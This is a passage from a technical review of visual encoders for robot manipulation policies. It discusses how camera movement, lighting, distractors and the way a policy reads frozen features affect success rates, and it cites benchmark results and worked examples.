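*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compares encoders trained to reconstruct images with semantic encoders, which are trained to capture content, as the basis for a robot's world model. When distractors appeared or the instructions changed, success was 13.6 percentage points higher with the semantic encoders (95% interval 8.8 to 18.4). In familiar conditions, it was 9.8 points higher (2.5 to 17.7). The intervals overlap so much that reconstruction encoders may be worse for this purpose in general, without being more fragile. The 13.6-point difference also includes tests with changed instructions, so it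 doesn't isolate the effect of visual changes.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) uses encoders as a training target. Its policy is a vision-language-action model that sees through the frozen Qwen3.5 encoder. During training, an extra branch of the network has to predict what the main camera will show about half a second later, in the form of another encoder's features. With g for the branch's prediction and Z for the rescaled features of the future image, one version of the training minimises

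L = L_action + average of (g − Z)²

The branch disappears once training is over. It can therefore improve the policy only by changing what the shared part of the network represents.

*Ego Guidance* compares six targets on LIBERO-plus, with success rates averaged over seven kinds of change, including lighting, background texture, sensor noise and object layout. The policy scored 76.2% with SigLIP 2's features as the target, 75.6% with the Qwen3.5 encoder's and 74.9% with DINOv2's. It scored 60.0% with Wan-VAE, a compressor trained to reconstruct pixels. The other two targets, V-JEPA 2 and LingBot-Vision, also scored higher than Wan-VAE.

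The order of the top three means little, because in a separate run of what appears to be the same set-up, SigLIP 2 scored 74.3%, nearly two points lower than in the main comparison and below DINOv2. The best target also varied with the kind of change. The Qwen3.5 encoder's features worked best under new lighting and backgrounds, and DINOv2's worked best under sensor noise and new layouts.

The 16-point gap between the SigLIP 2 and Wan-VAE targets fits the idea that a policy benefits more from predicting content than appearance. But the targets also differ in size. SigLIP 2 describes an image with about 295,000 numbers and Wan-VAE with about 12,000, so the Wan-VAE branch had much less to learn from. The average also includes changes that aren't just nuisances, such as new object layouts, which can require a new movement.

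The same study suggests a partial explanation for why video of people helped so little in Burns and colleagues' tests. Adding unfiltered Ego4D clips to the training data made the policy worse under these changes than training on robot data alone. Adding only clips with a steady camera and visible hands, about a quarter of the footage, made it better. With a different, already curated collection, increasing the amount of video from zero to 1,500 hours steadily raised success in the altered scenes but made little difference in the familiar ones. Relevant video may therefore improve robustness if footage of people walking about and looking around is removed. Testing whether the same holds for frozen encoders would require retraining R3M or MVP on filtered clips.

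Large models trained on robot data still have this problem. *Ego Guidance* also tests its policy on a real two-armed robot against π0.5, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large amounts of robot data. In each condition, each policy made ten attempts at moving a cucumber between plates and ten at passing a flower from one hand to the other.

| Condition | π0.5, successes out of 20 | *Ego Guidance* policy, successes out of 20 |
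|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 18 | 17 |
| Dimmed white light and a flickering coloured lamp | 12 | 11 |
| Chequered tablecloth | 9 | 10 |
| Similar objects beside the target | 7 | 5 |

The two policies' totals are too close to show which is better, but both policies clearly did worse with the tablecloth and the added objects. The distractors were harder than a book or a toy tower because they resembled the target. A carrot lay beside the cucumber, and more flowers stood beside the flower. Extra flowers are unusual distractors because they belong to the category the robot is supposed to pick up.

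The carrot is a fairer test, but a failure there has at least two possible causes. The features might not distinguish a carrot from a cucumber well enough, or they might distinguish the two but the policy learned to reach for the long object on the plate. That rule would have been correct in every demonstration without a carrot.

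## What happens when the camera moves?

When the camera moves, a policy can pick the right object and still reach to the wrong place, because a given direction in the image now corresponds to a different direction on the table. This error differs from reaching for the carrot, where the policy has picked the wrong object.

Suppose a camera looks straight down on a table, and the policy has learned to move the gripper in whatever direction the block lies in the image. The block is 10 cm from the gripper. Someone then turns the camera by 30 degrees about its vertical axis. The block now appears 30 degrees away from its old direction, the gripper travels 10 cm along that line, and it ends up

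2 × 10 × sin(15°) = 5.2 cm

from the block. Nothing on the table has changed, and the encoder may have located the block and the gripper perfectly in the image.

Let u be the displacement from gripper to block as seen in the image, θ the camera's angle, and R(θ) a rotation by that angle. The correct movement is

a = R(θ)u

The correct movement for the same u depends on the camera angle θ, so a policy that receives u without information about θ can't be right for both cameras. A new tablecloth doesn't change the correct movement, so the policy only has to ignore it.

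An encoder can produce the same output from every camera and still be useless for reaching, for example if it records only that there is a block and a gripper on the table. The policy needs the block's position relative to the robot, which requires some information about where the camera is. *PAIR* (2026) describes two ways a policy might get this information: from visual cues such as the robot's base, or by combining the image with the robot's internal state.

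Taking a new image after each movement helps a policy correct its course. Even if the policy in the example makes the same mistake each time, the gripper's distance from the block shrinks from 10 cm to 5.2, then 2.7, then 1.4 cm. But if the camera has turned by more than 60 degrees, each full-length step leaves the gripper farther from the block than before.

### A new policy for each camera, or a new camera for one policy

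Papers report two different experiments as tests across viewpoints. In one, researchers train and test a separate policy at each camera position and average the results. In the other, they train a policy with some cameras and test it with others.

In the R3M experiments, Nair and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of nine camera positions, three per simulator. R3M performed best at all nine, while the order of CLIP and MoCo depended on the view. Burns and colleagues also trained separate policies for their two camera angles. Ma and colleagues counted 12 kitchen tasks seen from three cameras as 36 tasks, and supplied goal images for each view.

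These experiments show that an encoder's lead doesn't depend on one favorable camera position, but they don't test what happens when the camera moves after training. A policy trained from scratch with the turned camera would learn the 30-degree correction and reach the block every time.

Policies built on R3M and MVP have had some testing with a moved camera. In THE COLOSSEUM, Pumacay and colleagues found that changing the camera position was among the changes that hurt both policies most. VIP has had less testing of this kind, and none of the moved-camera experiments by Pumacay, Xie, Fei, Jiang or Jeong and their colleagues included it. Its smooth embedding distances are therefore not evidence that a VIP policy would still work if the camera were bumped.

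### How hard is a new camera compared with a new tablecloth?

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested a real robot with a camera in its head, changing one thing in the scene at a time. Its policy had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations, all with the head at the same angle, and had to pick up six named objects.

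| Condition | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Original scene | 91.7 |
| New background | 88.9 |
| New lighting | 83.3 |
| New distractors | 80.6 |
| New table texture | 52.8 |
| New head angle | 45.8 |

Performance was worst with the new head camera angles, but the 7-point gap between them and the new table textures could easily be chance. There were two new angles and three new textures, with 12 trials each, for totals of 24 and 36 trials. Both changes were clearly harder than the others.

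Xie and colleagues also built a simulated version on top of MetaWorld, in which new object textures were about as hard as new camera positions. The camera movements were small compared with the 70 cm table. In the narrowest setting, the camera shifted by at most 2.5 cm along each axis, and the loss in success roughly doubled as the range grew towards 7.5 cm. Policies built on R3M or CLIP did well in the training scenes, but their success dropped a lot on average across seven kinds of change, including camera position.

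In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved the camera much farther. They placed it at up to twice its original distance, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or kept it in place and turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They tested ten vision-language-action models, including several versions of OpenVLA. The table shows six of them and the average over all ten.

| Model | Original (%) | Camera (%) | Lighting (%) | Background (%) |
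|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

Moving the camera was the hardest of the seven kinds of change on average, followed closely by a new starting pose for the arm (30.5%). Both alter the relation between what the robot sees and how it should move.

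The two OpenVLA-OFT rows show that some of the better scores depend little on handling a new viewpoint. LIBERO-plus moves only the external camera, so a model that also has a wrist camera can rely on that camera's usual view. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's image with a black frame, three models still succeeded 43 to 67% of the time. A score of about 60% with a moved camera may therefore mean that the policy handled the new view, or that it did the task without using that view.

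Newer models do better overall, but a high overall score can hide a weak camera score, because the camera is moved in only 1,599 of the benchmark's 10,030 test scenes (*DIVA*, 2026). *ΔWAM* (2026), for example, reports 87.8% across all changes but 60.9% with a moved camera, where its best competitor reached 75.8%.

The two studies disagree about what happens when the camera moves and something else changes too. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, most pairs of changes were no harder than the harder change alone. Fei and colleagues consistently found that adding a second change reduced the success rate by a larger proportion than making that change alone. If Xie and colleagues' pattern had held, the proportion would have been no larger. Different policies and much larger camera movements might explain the disagreement, but neither study settles it.

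### A frozen encoder and 15 new cameras

Vision-language-action models usually adjust their encoders during training, so their failures are weak evidence about frozen features. Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026) tested frozen encoders more directly in *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*. They recorded five simulated tasks from 25 cameras spread over 180 degrees around the robot, trained on 10 of them and tested on the other 15. The frozen encoders included an ordinary ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and their own encoder, VILA, which they pretrained on robot recordings from the 10 training cameras.

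| Task | ResNet, training cameras (%) | ResNet, new cameras (%) | VILA, training cameras (%) | VILA, new cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 76.0 | 47.3 | 72.0 | 60.7 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 14.0 | 0.4 | 34.5 | 10.4 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Load a coffee machine | 6.5 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 4.0 |
| Put a mug in a drawer | 5.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 15.0 |

Only the first row is much use for judging the ResNet's robustness, because the ResNet rarely succeeded at the harder tasks even with the original cameras. The images were also only 64 pixels wide, which probably hurt the ResNet because it was pretrained on larger photographs. On lifting, the ResNet kept 62% of its success with new cameras, while VILA kept 84%. Fine-tuning the ResNet raised its success rate with new cameras to 77%, higher than frozen VILA's.

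VILA's training differs from that of R3M, MVP and VIP in using the robot's actions. The network looks at two frames from one camera and compresses the change between them into a short code. Let d_ij be the average squared difference between the action sequences recorded in clips i and j, and s_ij the similarity of their codes. One part of the loss is

L = −Σ w_ij log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_l exp(s_il/τ)], with w_ij proportional to exp(−d_ij/β)

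where τ and β are constants. Clips with identical actions get the largest weight, so training pulls their codes together even if they come from opposite sides of the table. A second network then learns to predict the code from the current image alone, and its features go to the policy.

This loss rewards something close to the correction in the overhead example. Two clips that look alike but involve different robot movements should get different codes, so encoding u alone isn't enough to keep the loss low.

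R3M, MVP and VIP are missing from this comparison, which would have been a good place to test them.

### Do the features contain three-dimensional structure?

Correcting for a new viewpoint would be easier if the encoder represented the scene's three-dimensional layout. To test for this, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, trained probes on frozen features to predict the distance and orientation of the surface at each pixel. They also matched patches with similar features between two pictures of the same object or room, without any training, and checked whether the matches fell on the same physical point.

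DINOv2 estimated distance and orientation best, capturing fine details such as a cow's ear. CLIP and the masked autoencoder seemed to encode little about distance beyond rough regularities, such as the floor at the bottom of a picture being close. Matching across views worked well for small changes of viewpoint but deteriorated quickly for larger ones, even with DINOv2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fell from among the best to among the worst as the change in viewpoint grew. When a chair was seen from a new side, it matched one leg to another, which suggests that its features encoded "chair leg" and a position in the image more than a particular leg.

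For a robot, that would mean reaching for the wrong leg. But the study didn't test R3M, MVP or VIP, and the masked autoencoder's poor result doesn't necessarily apply to MVP, even though MVP was trained the same way.

*SPA* (2024) reached nearly the opposite ranking with a different test. It used a small network to predict how the camera had moved between two pictures from their frozen features. DINOv2's rotation error was nearly three times MVP's (0.212 against 0.077), and VC-1 and the masked autoencoder did slightly better than MVP. *SPA* argues that earlier tests let DINOv2 "cheat", since an encoder can match a handle in two pictures by recognising handles, without encoding geometry.

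An encoder can evidently be good at one kind of geometry and poor at another, so neither ranking is definitive. *ImageNet3D* (2024) used a linear probe to predict the orientation of single objects. DINOv2 came first again and the masked autoencoder second, but the gap between encoders was smaller than El Banani and colleagues had found. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) warns that depth and consistency between views aren't necessarily the best measures for comparing different families of models.

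The test in *SPA* is closest to what the overhead policy lacked, because it tests for information about the camera. MVP did well on it, but moving the camera badly hurt the MVP policy in THE COLOSSEUM. These results are compatible because θ never varies when the demonstrations use one camera position, so behaviour cloning can't teach a policy how to use information about θ, even if the embedding contains it.

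### Adding cameras to the training data

One remedy is to vary the camera during training. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 varied demonstrations and continued training one version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The demonstrations came from the same automated system as the test scenes, so the result shows that a policy can learn to handle the kinds of changes it was trained on.

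*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) separates the effect of having more camera views from the effect of how training uses them. All four policies below were evaluated on the LIBERO-plus camera test.

| Training | Usual camera (%) | Moved camera (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Mixed cameras | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| The same moments rendered from two cameras | 93.6 | 79.8 |
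| The same, with a penalty for inconsistent actions | 94.2 | 87.2 |

Most of the gain came from adding cameras, though mixing them naively lowered performance with the usual camera by 12 points. Penalizing the policy for choosing different actions when it sees the same moment from two cameras added another 7.4 points on identical data. This penalty encourages consistent actions but lets the features differ.

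Changing the camera's distance hurt the one-camera policy by far the most, leaving it with a 1.1% success rate. Moving the camera farther away preserves directions but changes scale. From twice as far away, a 10 cm gap covers half as many pixels, so a policy that estimates distances from the image moves only 5 cm. The same policy succeeded 45.7% of the time when the camera was turned by 10 degrees, but the comparison isn't quite fair because doubling the distance is a bigger change.

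Rendering extra views is easy in a simulator. For a real robot, Jeong and colleagues turned recordings from one camera into 27 views using ZeroNVS, a network that generates pictures of a scene from new viewpoints. They trained on four of these views and tested on held-out ones. With VILA, the robot put a block in a cup in 19 of 30 attempts, against 1 of 30 with the ImageNet ResNet, although both were trained on the same generated views. Even though the views differed by only 5 degrees or 5 cm, the extra pictures alone helped surprisingly little here.

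Another approach is to pretrain on several views at once. *3D-MVP* (2024) hides parts of multi-view 3D scenes and learns to fill them in. It builds on a policy that turns depth measurements into a point cloud and redraws it from fixed virtual cameras. *Hyperbolic Multiview Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) averaged 47.5% on THE COLOSSEUM, compared with 35.6% for *3D-MVP*. That average also covers changes in colour, texture and size, so we can't tell from it how much the camera result improved. Depth doesn't remove the problem entirely, because these policies still depend on knowing where the depth cameras are, as *RayViT* (2026) points out.

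### Telling the policy where the camera is

If the position of the camera is known, the policy can simply receive it. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, give it six extra numbers for every pixel, which describe the line from the camera through that pixel into the scene. Three numbers are the line's direction d. The other three are its moment,

m = C × d

where C is the camera's position and × is the cross product. The length of m is the distance from the line to the origin of the coordinate system. For a camera 1 m above the origin and pointing straight down, the central pixel has d = (0, 0, −1) and m = (0, 0, 0). Shift the camera 10 cm to the side and d stays the same, but m becomes (0, 0.1, 0). If someone turns the overhead camera by 30 degrees instead, the lines for all the other pixels turn with it, which supplies the missing θ.

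Jiang and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, with training and test cameras spread over 180 degrees and no wrist camera. The average success rate rose from 25.4% to 35.3% for ACT, from 17.3% to 27.9% for Diffusion Policy (which produces actions by gradually removing noise), and from 31.3% to 43.1% for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. Every policy improved on every task, though some gains were tiny. Without the extra numbers, policies needed several times as many training cameras to do equally well. Random cropping, which they compare to adding virtual cameras, also raised success on the three tasks where they tested it.

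Their most useful experiment for judging encoders tests the role of the background. In one version of each task, the robot always stood at the same place relative to the table and floor, and in the other, its place varied. Without camera information, ACT did worse on all six tasks when the robot's place varied. It had apparently been using the table and floor to infer the camera's position relative to the robot, which works only if the robot's place is fixed. An encoder that discards the background, as R3M's designers wanted, would also discard this clue, but keeping the background lets the policy rely on a clue that can fail when someone moves the furniture.

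Camera information worked much less well when Jeong and colleagues used it as a baseline. On lifting a block, the policy given this information reached 72% with the training cameras and 46% with new ones, while the fine-tuned ResNet without it reached 97% and 77%. Because the policy was already behind with familiar cameras, the problem was probably in how it learned the task, so the result is weak evidence against using camera information. *PAIR* raises a more basic doubt, that describing the camera's rays doesn't by itself connect the visual features to the state of the robot. It therefore expresses the rays relative to the gripper and the robot's base, and trains the features to agree with the joint readings.

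Researchers can also change the actions instead of the input. Jiang and colleagues got the best results when the policy output small movements relative to the gripper's current pose, and noticeably worse ones with absolute positions. This may be because relative movements let the policy keep correcting itself, as in the overhead example. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), the policy chooses a local coordinate frame from what it observes and expresses its actions in that frame. The paper reports 69.7% on LIBERO-plus with a moved camera.

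Jiang and colleagues trained ACT with R3M weights, with ImageNet weights and with no pretraining, and success rates were about the same. ACT normally updates its encoder during training, and these policies learned from many cameras, so we can't infer from this result how frozen R3M features would have done.

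## Is the relevant information missing, or present and unused?

When a robot misses a block lit by a new lamp, the encoder may have discarded the block's position, or the policy may be failing to use it. The first problem calls for a new encoder, the second only for a better way of reading the features. To tell which problem it is, researchers probe the frozen features for the block's position, then keep the encoder fixed and change only how the policy reads the features.

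In several of these experiments, replacing the module that reads the features restored much of the lost success, so the features contained information the policy had not been using. But some fixes also give the policy extra input, such as a clock or an earlier frame, so they are weaker evidence that the features already contained the missing information.

### Probes and readers

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the embedding z and predicts a property s, such as the block's position, as

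ŝ = Wz + b

Researchers fit W and b on some images and measure the squared error on others. The natural yardstick is the error from always guessing the average, which equals the variance of s:

R² = 1 − (error of the probe) / (variance of s)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that learned nothing scores about 0.

An attentive probe reads the patch vectors f₁ to f_N instead of a single vector. It learns a query q, which it compares with every patch, and two matrices, W_K and W_V. With d for the length of the query, the weight of patch i and the resulting vector are

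α_i = exp(q·W_K f_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·W_K f_j / √d)

z = Σ_i α_i W_V f_i

A small predictor then takes z as input. The probe learns one query and uses it for every image, so it looks for the same kind of patch in each.

Suppose the block fills one of 196 patches. Plain averaging gives that patch a weight of 0.5%. If the attentive probe gives the block's patch a score of 8 and every other patch a score of 0, the block's patch gets a weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 195), or 94%. If a new tablecloth then adds 1 to some feature in 150 of the other patches without changing their scores, the plain average of that feature rises by 0.77 and the attentive average by 0.05.

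The choice of probe matters most for encoders trained to fill in masked patches. MVP's loss never applies directly to the summary token, so a linear probe on that token can understate how much information the patch vectors contain.

Changing how a policy reads the features works like an attentive probe, with the expert's action as the target. Let F be the frozen patch features and g(F) whatever the new reader passes on. For any property s of the scene,

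I(s; g(F)) ≤ I(s; F)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A reader can select and rearrange, but it can't add facts about the scene. If a robot with a new reader finds the block it used to miss, F must have contained something that locates the block.

### What a good probe score leaves open

A successful probe shows that information is present, but a policy may still ignore it, as with the block by the window.

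A high probe score can also overstate how well a representation encodes an object's position. Suppose a bowl stands near 0 cm in half the tasks and near 40 cm in the other half, and its position varies within each task with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The variance over all images is 20² + 2² = 404. A probe that only identifies the task and predicts the bowl's average position for that task has a mean squared error of 4, so its R² is 0.99. Grasping the bowl also requires predicting how far it is from that average, which this probe cannot do. Calculating the error separately for each task would expose the problem.

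In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, π0 and one they built) use task-relevant visual information. In 1,500 recorded robot runs, they located the image patches showing the arm, the object and the area where the two interact. They then set those patches' vectors to zero at one layer and measured how far the predicted action was from the recorded one. The error rose substantially when they did this in early layers but hardly changed in the deepest layers, even with all of these patches zeroed.

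Luo and colleagues conclude that the deep layers underuse the relevant parts of the image. A more mundane explanation is that attention has already copied the information from those patches into the vectors that produce the action, so the model no longer needs the patches. The experiment does show that all three models depend on these patches in the early layers, which no probe could have shown.

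### V-JEPA 2 against DINOv2 and SigLIP

Miao and colleagues probed for relevant and irrelevant information in the same three frozen encoders. On LIBERO-10, the benchmark's ten long tasks, one probe predicted the current state of the arm and the relevant objects from the two most recent frames, and another predicted how much that state would change over the next ten steps. On LIBERO-plus, they tried to recover the lighting parameters and the background texture from the first frame of each run.

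V-JEPA 2 had the lowest error on both state tests and the highest error on lighting and background. Miao and colleagues had hoped for this pattern, and they interpret it as evidence that V-JEPA 2 keeps task-relevant information and discards the rest.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The paper calls the probe lightweight, but it is a 12-layer transformer, probably with around 100 million weights at its stated widths. A result from a probe that size is weak evidence of what a small policy could extract from 25 demonstrations. The paper splits the data 8:1:1 for training, validation and testing, but doesn't specify whether frames from one demonstration could appear in more than one part. The ten tasks also have different scenes, so the bowl problem applies.

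The two halves of the comparison use different numbers of frames, which concerns me more than a casual reader might expect from the size of the probe.

The state probes received two frames, while the lighting and background probes received one. V-JEPA 2 learned from video, so it may do worse on every probe when given a single frame. Running the state probe on single frames too would show whether it does.

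Miao and colleagues then added V-JEPA 2's features to a simple vision-language-action model that they trained on a tenth of the LIBERO demonstrations.

| Test | Without V-JEPA 2 (%) | With V-JEPA 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged scenes | 61.7 | 69.1 |
| New lighting | 26.3 | 38.0 |
| New background | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| New layout | 26.9 | 32.8 |
| Sensor noise | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Moved camera | 0.1 | 0.4 |

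The model kept 55% of its original success under new lighting, up from 43%, and 35% under new backgrounds, up from 16%. These gains are larger than a general improvement would produce, and they fit the probe results. But the background gain came almost entirely from the suites for spatial reasoning (10.5% to 44.2%) and following instructions (19.6% to 36.3%), while the long tasks barely improved (7.3% to 8.0%).

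Swapping in other encoders on the long tasks gave 33.6% for SigLIP and 41.0% for V-JEPA 2, compared with 25.8% with no added encoder. DINOv2 appears twice in the results table, at 26.0% and 31.2%, both below V-JEPA 2. On five MetaWorld tasks from CortexBench, V-JEPA 2 averaged 90.4%, slightly above VC-1's 88.8% but below the 96.0% that R3M scored on the same tasks in the original benchmark.

The simple model received only the current frame, and adding V-JEPA 2 gave it both a second encoder and an earlier frame. The gains show that the policy wasn't using some useful information before, but none of these results shows why. The first encoder may have discarded the information, the policy may have failed to use it, or the single frame may not have contained it.

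### Before and after a grasp

Some information is present but so faint that it becomes harder to tell missing from unused. For example, suppose a gripper comes down on a cube, closes and lifts it. The images taken when the gripper is two centimetres above the table are nearly the same on the way down and on the way up. Only a few patches change, because the fingers have closed and the cube has risen, but the correct action is to move down in the first case and up in the second.

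If the features were identical when the gripper should move down and when it should move up, behaviour cloning would average the two actions. With −1 for down and +1 for up, the output a that minimises (a + 1)² + (a − 1)² is 0, so the gripper hovers. If one feature is −0.01 on the way down and +0.01 on the way up, a policy can multiply it by 100 to get the correct actions. But a lamp that shifts the same feature by 0.02 would then turn "down" into "up".

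Tsagkas and colleagues described this problem in February 2025, in a paper that proposed both a time code and an attention layer. By November, they had split it into two papers. *The Temporal Trap* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues) keeps the time code and adds measurements of the problem, and the other paper covers the attention layer.

They measure how similar neighbouring frames look to the policy. With z_n for the embedding of frame n and z̄ for the task's average embedding, the score is the average of

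cos(z_n − z̄, z_{n+1} − z̄)

over 14 encoders and ten MetaWorld tasks, and it came to 0.97. A second score compares every frame with every other frame in the run and came to 0.94. That one doesn't subtract the average embedding, so a large constant feature could push it up even if the rest of the embedding varied a lot.

Tsagkas and colleagues also trained a small probe to predict how far through the task the robot was. If progress runs from 0 to 1, always answering "halfway" gives a squared error of about 0.083. The probe's squared error was roughly 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the encoder, so its predictions were typically off by 16 to 21% of the task. The features therefore contain some information about progress. Encoders with lower error tended to give better policies (correlation −0.63).

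The repair is to tell the policy what time it is. For step n, the policy receives the pairs

sin(2ᵏπn / sᵏ) and cos(2ᵏπn / sᵏ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

with s = 100 and 64 numbers in all. Taken literally, the pair for k = 1 repeats every 100 steps and the pair for k = 2 every 5,000, so most of the later pairs hardly change in an episode of at most 175 steps. The paper describes frequencies that rise with k, so the actual code may differ from the printed formula. Either version lets the policy tell step 20 from step 120.

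For comparison, another experiment gave the policy its three most recent embeddings and the differences between them. The table shows the change in average success for some of the encoders.

| Encoder | Recent frames added (points) | Time code added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | +11.9 | +15.1 |
| VIP | +4.1 | +14.5 |
| R3M | +3.9 | +7.8 |
| DINOv2 | −5.8 | +5.7 |
| VC-1 | +4.3 | +4.2 |
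| Average of all 14 | +2.2 | +7.2 |

The average rose from 56.1% to 63.4% with the time code. VIP gained more than any encoder except the masked autoencoder, which is surprising because VIP's loss is supposed to make embeddings track progress. One possible reason is that VIP measures progress as distance to a goal image, and these policies never received one. R3M gained less, but it was already among the best encoders in unchanged scenes, so its training on the order of frames may well have helped.

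Memory didn't replace the time code either. A transformer policy that read the last 12 steps of R3M features averaged 68.0% on four tasks without the time code and 86.3% with it. Three encoders built for video scored 56.9%, 45.5% and 18.8%, which ranged from no better than the average for still-image encoders to much worse.

The clock may have helped by giving the policy a shortcut, rather than by supplying a sense of progress that the features lacked. Elapsed time is a nuisance by the definition used here, because if someone holds the arm still for five seconds, the correct action stays the same while the clock runs on. A policy can rely on the clock as the block policy relied on brightness, and success in ordinary runs wouldn't reveal it. Tsagkas and colleagues point out that the demonstrations aren't synchronised, so the policy can't simply memorise an action for each step, but a rough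 correlation would be enough to mislead it. They also accept that the clock isn't a practical solution for real robots, partly because a robot may have to start midway through a task.

The grasping explanation only partly fits the results on individual tasks. In bin picking, the clock raised the score by 16.4 points and recent frames lowered it by 6.5. In pick and place, recent frames raised the score by 15.3 points and the clock lowered it by 3.0, even though both tasks require the gripper to go down, close and come up again. Testing a policy that is given the exact environment state, with and without the clock, would show how much of the gain from the clock is related to the encoder.

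### Letting the policy choose its patches

The attention layer is a cleaner test because it adds no new input. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) put this layer, which uses the same equations as the attentive probe, between the frozen encoder and a four-layer policy. The layer learns only from the expert's actions. They used the same 14 encoders, with 25 demonstrations for each of ten MetaWorld tasks, then changed the lighting or swapped in one of 30 table textures.

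In familiar scenes, average success rose only slightly with the layer, from 63.1% to 66.4%. In altered scenes, the layer helped most encoders and tripled the success rate for several, including VC-1, VIP and the masked autoencoder. Encoders trained by filling in masked patches gained the most.

Those familiar-scene averages are the same as in the February version, where every policy also had the time code. *The Temporal Trap* reports 56.1% without the time code, so the simulated policies probably still had it. Both sides of the comparison would have had it, so this doesn't undermine the result.

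Two other methods of reading the patches did worse. Spatial softmax, which reduces each feature map to the average position of its activity, helped slightly in familiar scenes. In altered scenes, it did worse than the global vector for all but three encoders. TokenLearner, which calculates its attention from each image instead of using a fixed query, did poorly in both familiar and altered scenes. A method that reads the patches evidently also has to select the right ones.

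The layer adds about 1.5 million weights to a policy of about 0.5 million, so the gain might come from the extra size. Tsagkas and colleagues tested this by giving the ordinary policy a deeper network with as many weights. The deeper policy still performed worse than the one with the added layer, though they tried this on only two tasks.

The real-robot results are the strongest evidence in this part of the literature. With DINOv3 features and 60 demonstrations, a small arm learned to pick up a blue box and drop it in a can. It was then tested in scenes that included up to seven everyday objects. A second arm learned to push an object across a table.

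| Test | Without attention layer (%) | With attention layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Box into can, familiar scene | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Box into can, added objects | 17.5 | 75.0 |
| Pushing, familiar scene | 80 | 80 |
| Pushing, added objects or new lighting | 0 | 100 |

The box scores come from 20 runs each and give half credit for a successful pick-up. The pushing test was smaller, but a few runs are enough to establish a gap between 0 and 100%. The encoder, the demonstrations and the cluttered scenes stayed the same, and only the module that reads the encoder's output changed. DINOv3's patches must therefore have contained the position of the box, which started anywhere along an arc of about 47 cm. The results don't show whether the patches also contained the position of the can, because the can never moved.

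It is less clear whether the original policy's input still contained information about the box. It must have in the familiar scene, because the policy reached 87.5% there. With seven more objects in view, the global vector might have lost that information or mixed it with information about everything else. A probe for the box's position, trained and tested on global vectors from cluttered scenes, would show which happened.

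The layer does not always help. No reader that Tsagkas and colleagues tried beat the plain global vector for CLIP or for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They suggest that these encoders' training emphasises the whole image, which leaves the patches less useful. In the February version, the layer also helped little with opening a drawer, and a large performance gap between familiar and altered scenes remained overall. Tsagkas and colleagues attributed most of that gap to behaviour cloning, since small errors push the robot into situations the expert never showed.

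A change in the scene can also draw attention to the wrong patches. In the 196-patch example, if the new tablecloth raises the score of its 150 patches from 0 to 5, the block's attention weight falls from 94% to 12%. This may be why the MVP policy's success rate on the two-armed robot fell by more than half with an extra bulb, even though the policy had access to every patch.

### Objects instead of patches

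*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* changes the reader in another way, by grouping patches into slots before they reach the policy. Each slot has a query, the slots compete for patches over several rounds, and each ends up with a vector summarising the patches assigned to it. The slot layer learns this grouping without labels, by reconstructing DINOv2's features from only ten slots.

The study compared global, patch and slot features from frozen encoders, using the same transformer policy for all. One slot model learned its grouping from ordinary photographs and the other from robot videos. The following success rates are for altered scenes in MetaWorld and on a real Franka arm with four tasks and 50 demonstrations each.

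| Features | Simulated distractors (%) | Simulated textures (%) | Simulated lighting (%) | Real distractors (%) | Real textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, global | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VC-1, global | 6 | 0 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| DINOv2, patches | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| Theia, patches | 65 | 28 | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| Slots, photographs | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| Slots, robot videos | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

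In familiar scenes, the slots trained on robot videos reached 76% on MetaWorld, 77% on LIBERO and 56% on the real arm, matching or beating the best alternatives. The study did not test altered scenes on LIBERO.

The slots trained on photographs are computed from the patches of the same frozen DINOv2, but under new textures and lighting, the policy using slots did about 20 points better in simulation than the policy using patches directly. DINOv2's patches therefore contained enough information to do the task in many scenes where the patch policy failed. The slots also carry over some information from earlier frames, but both policies receive a sequence of past observations.

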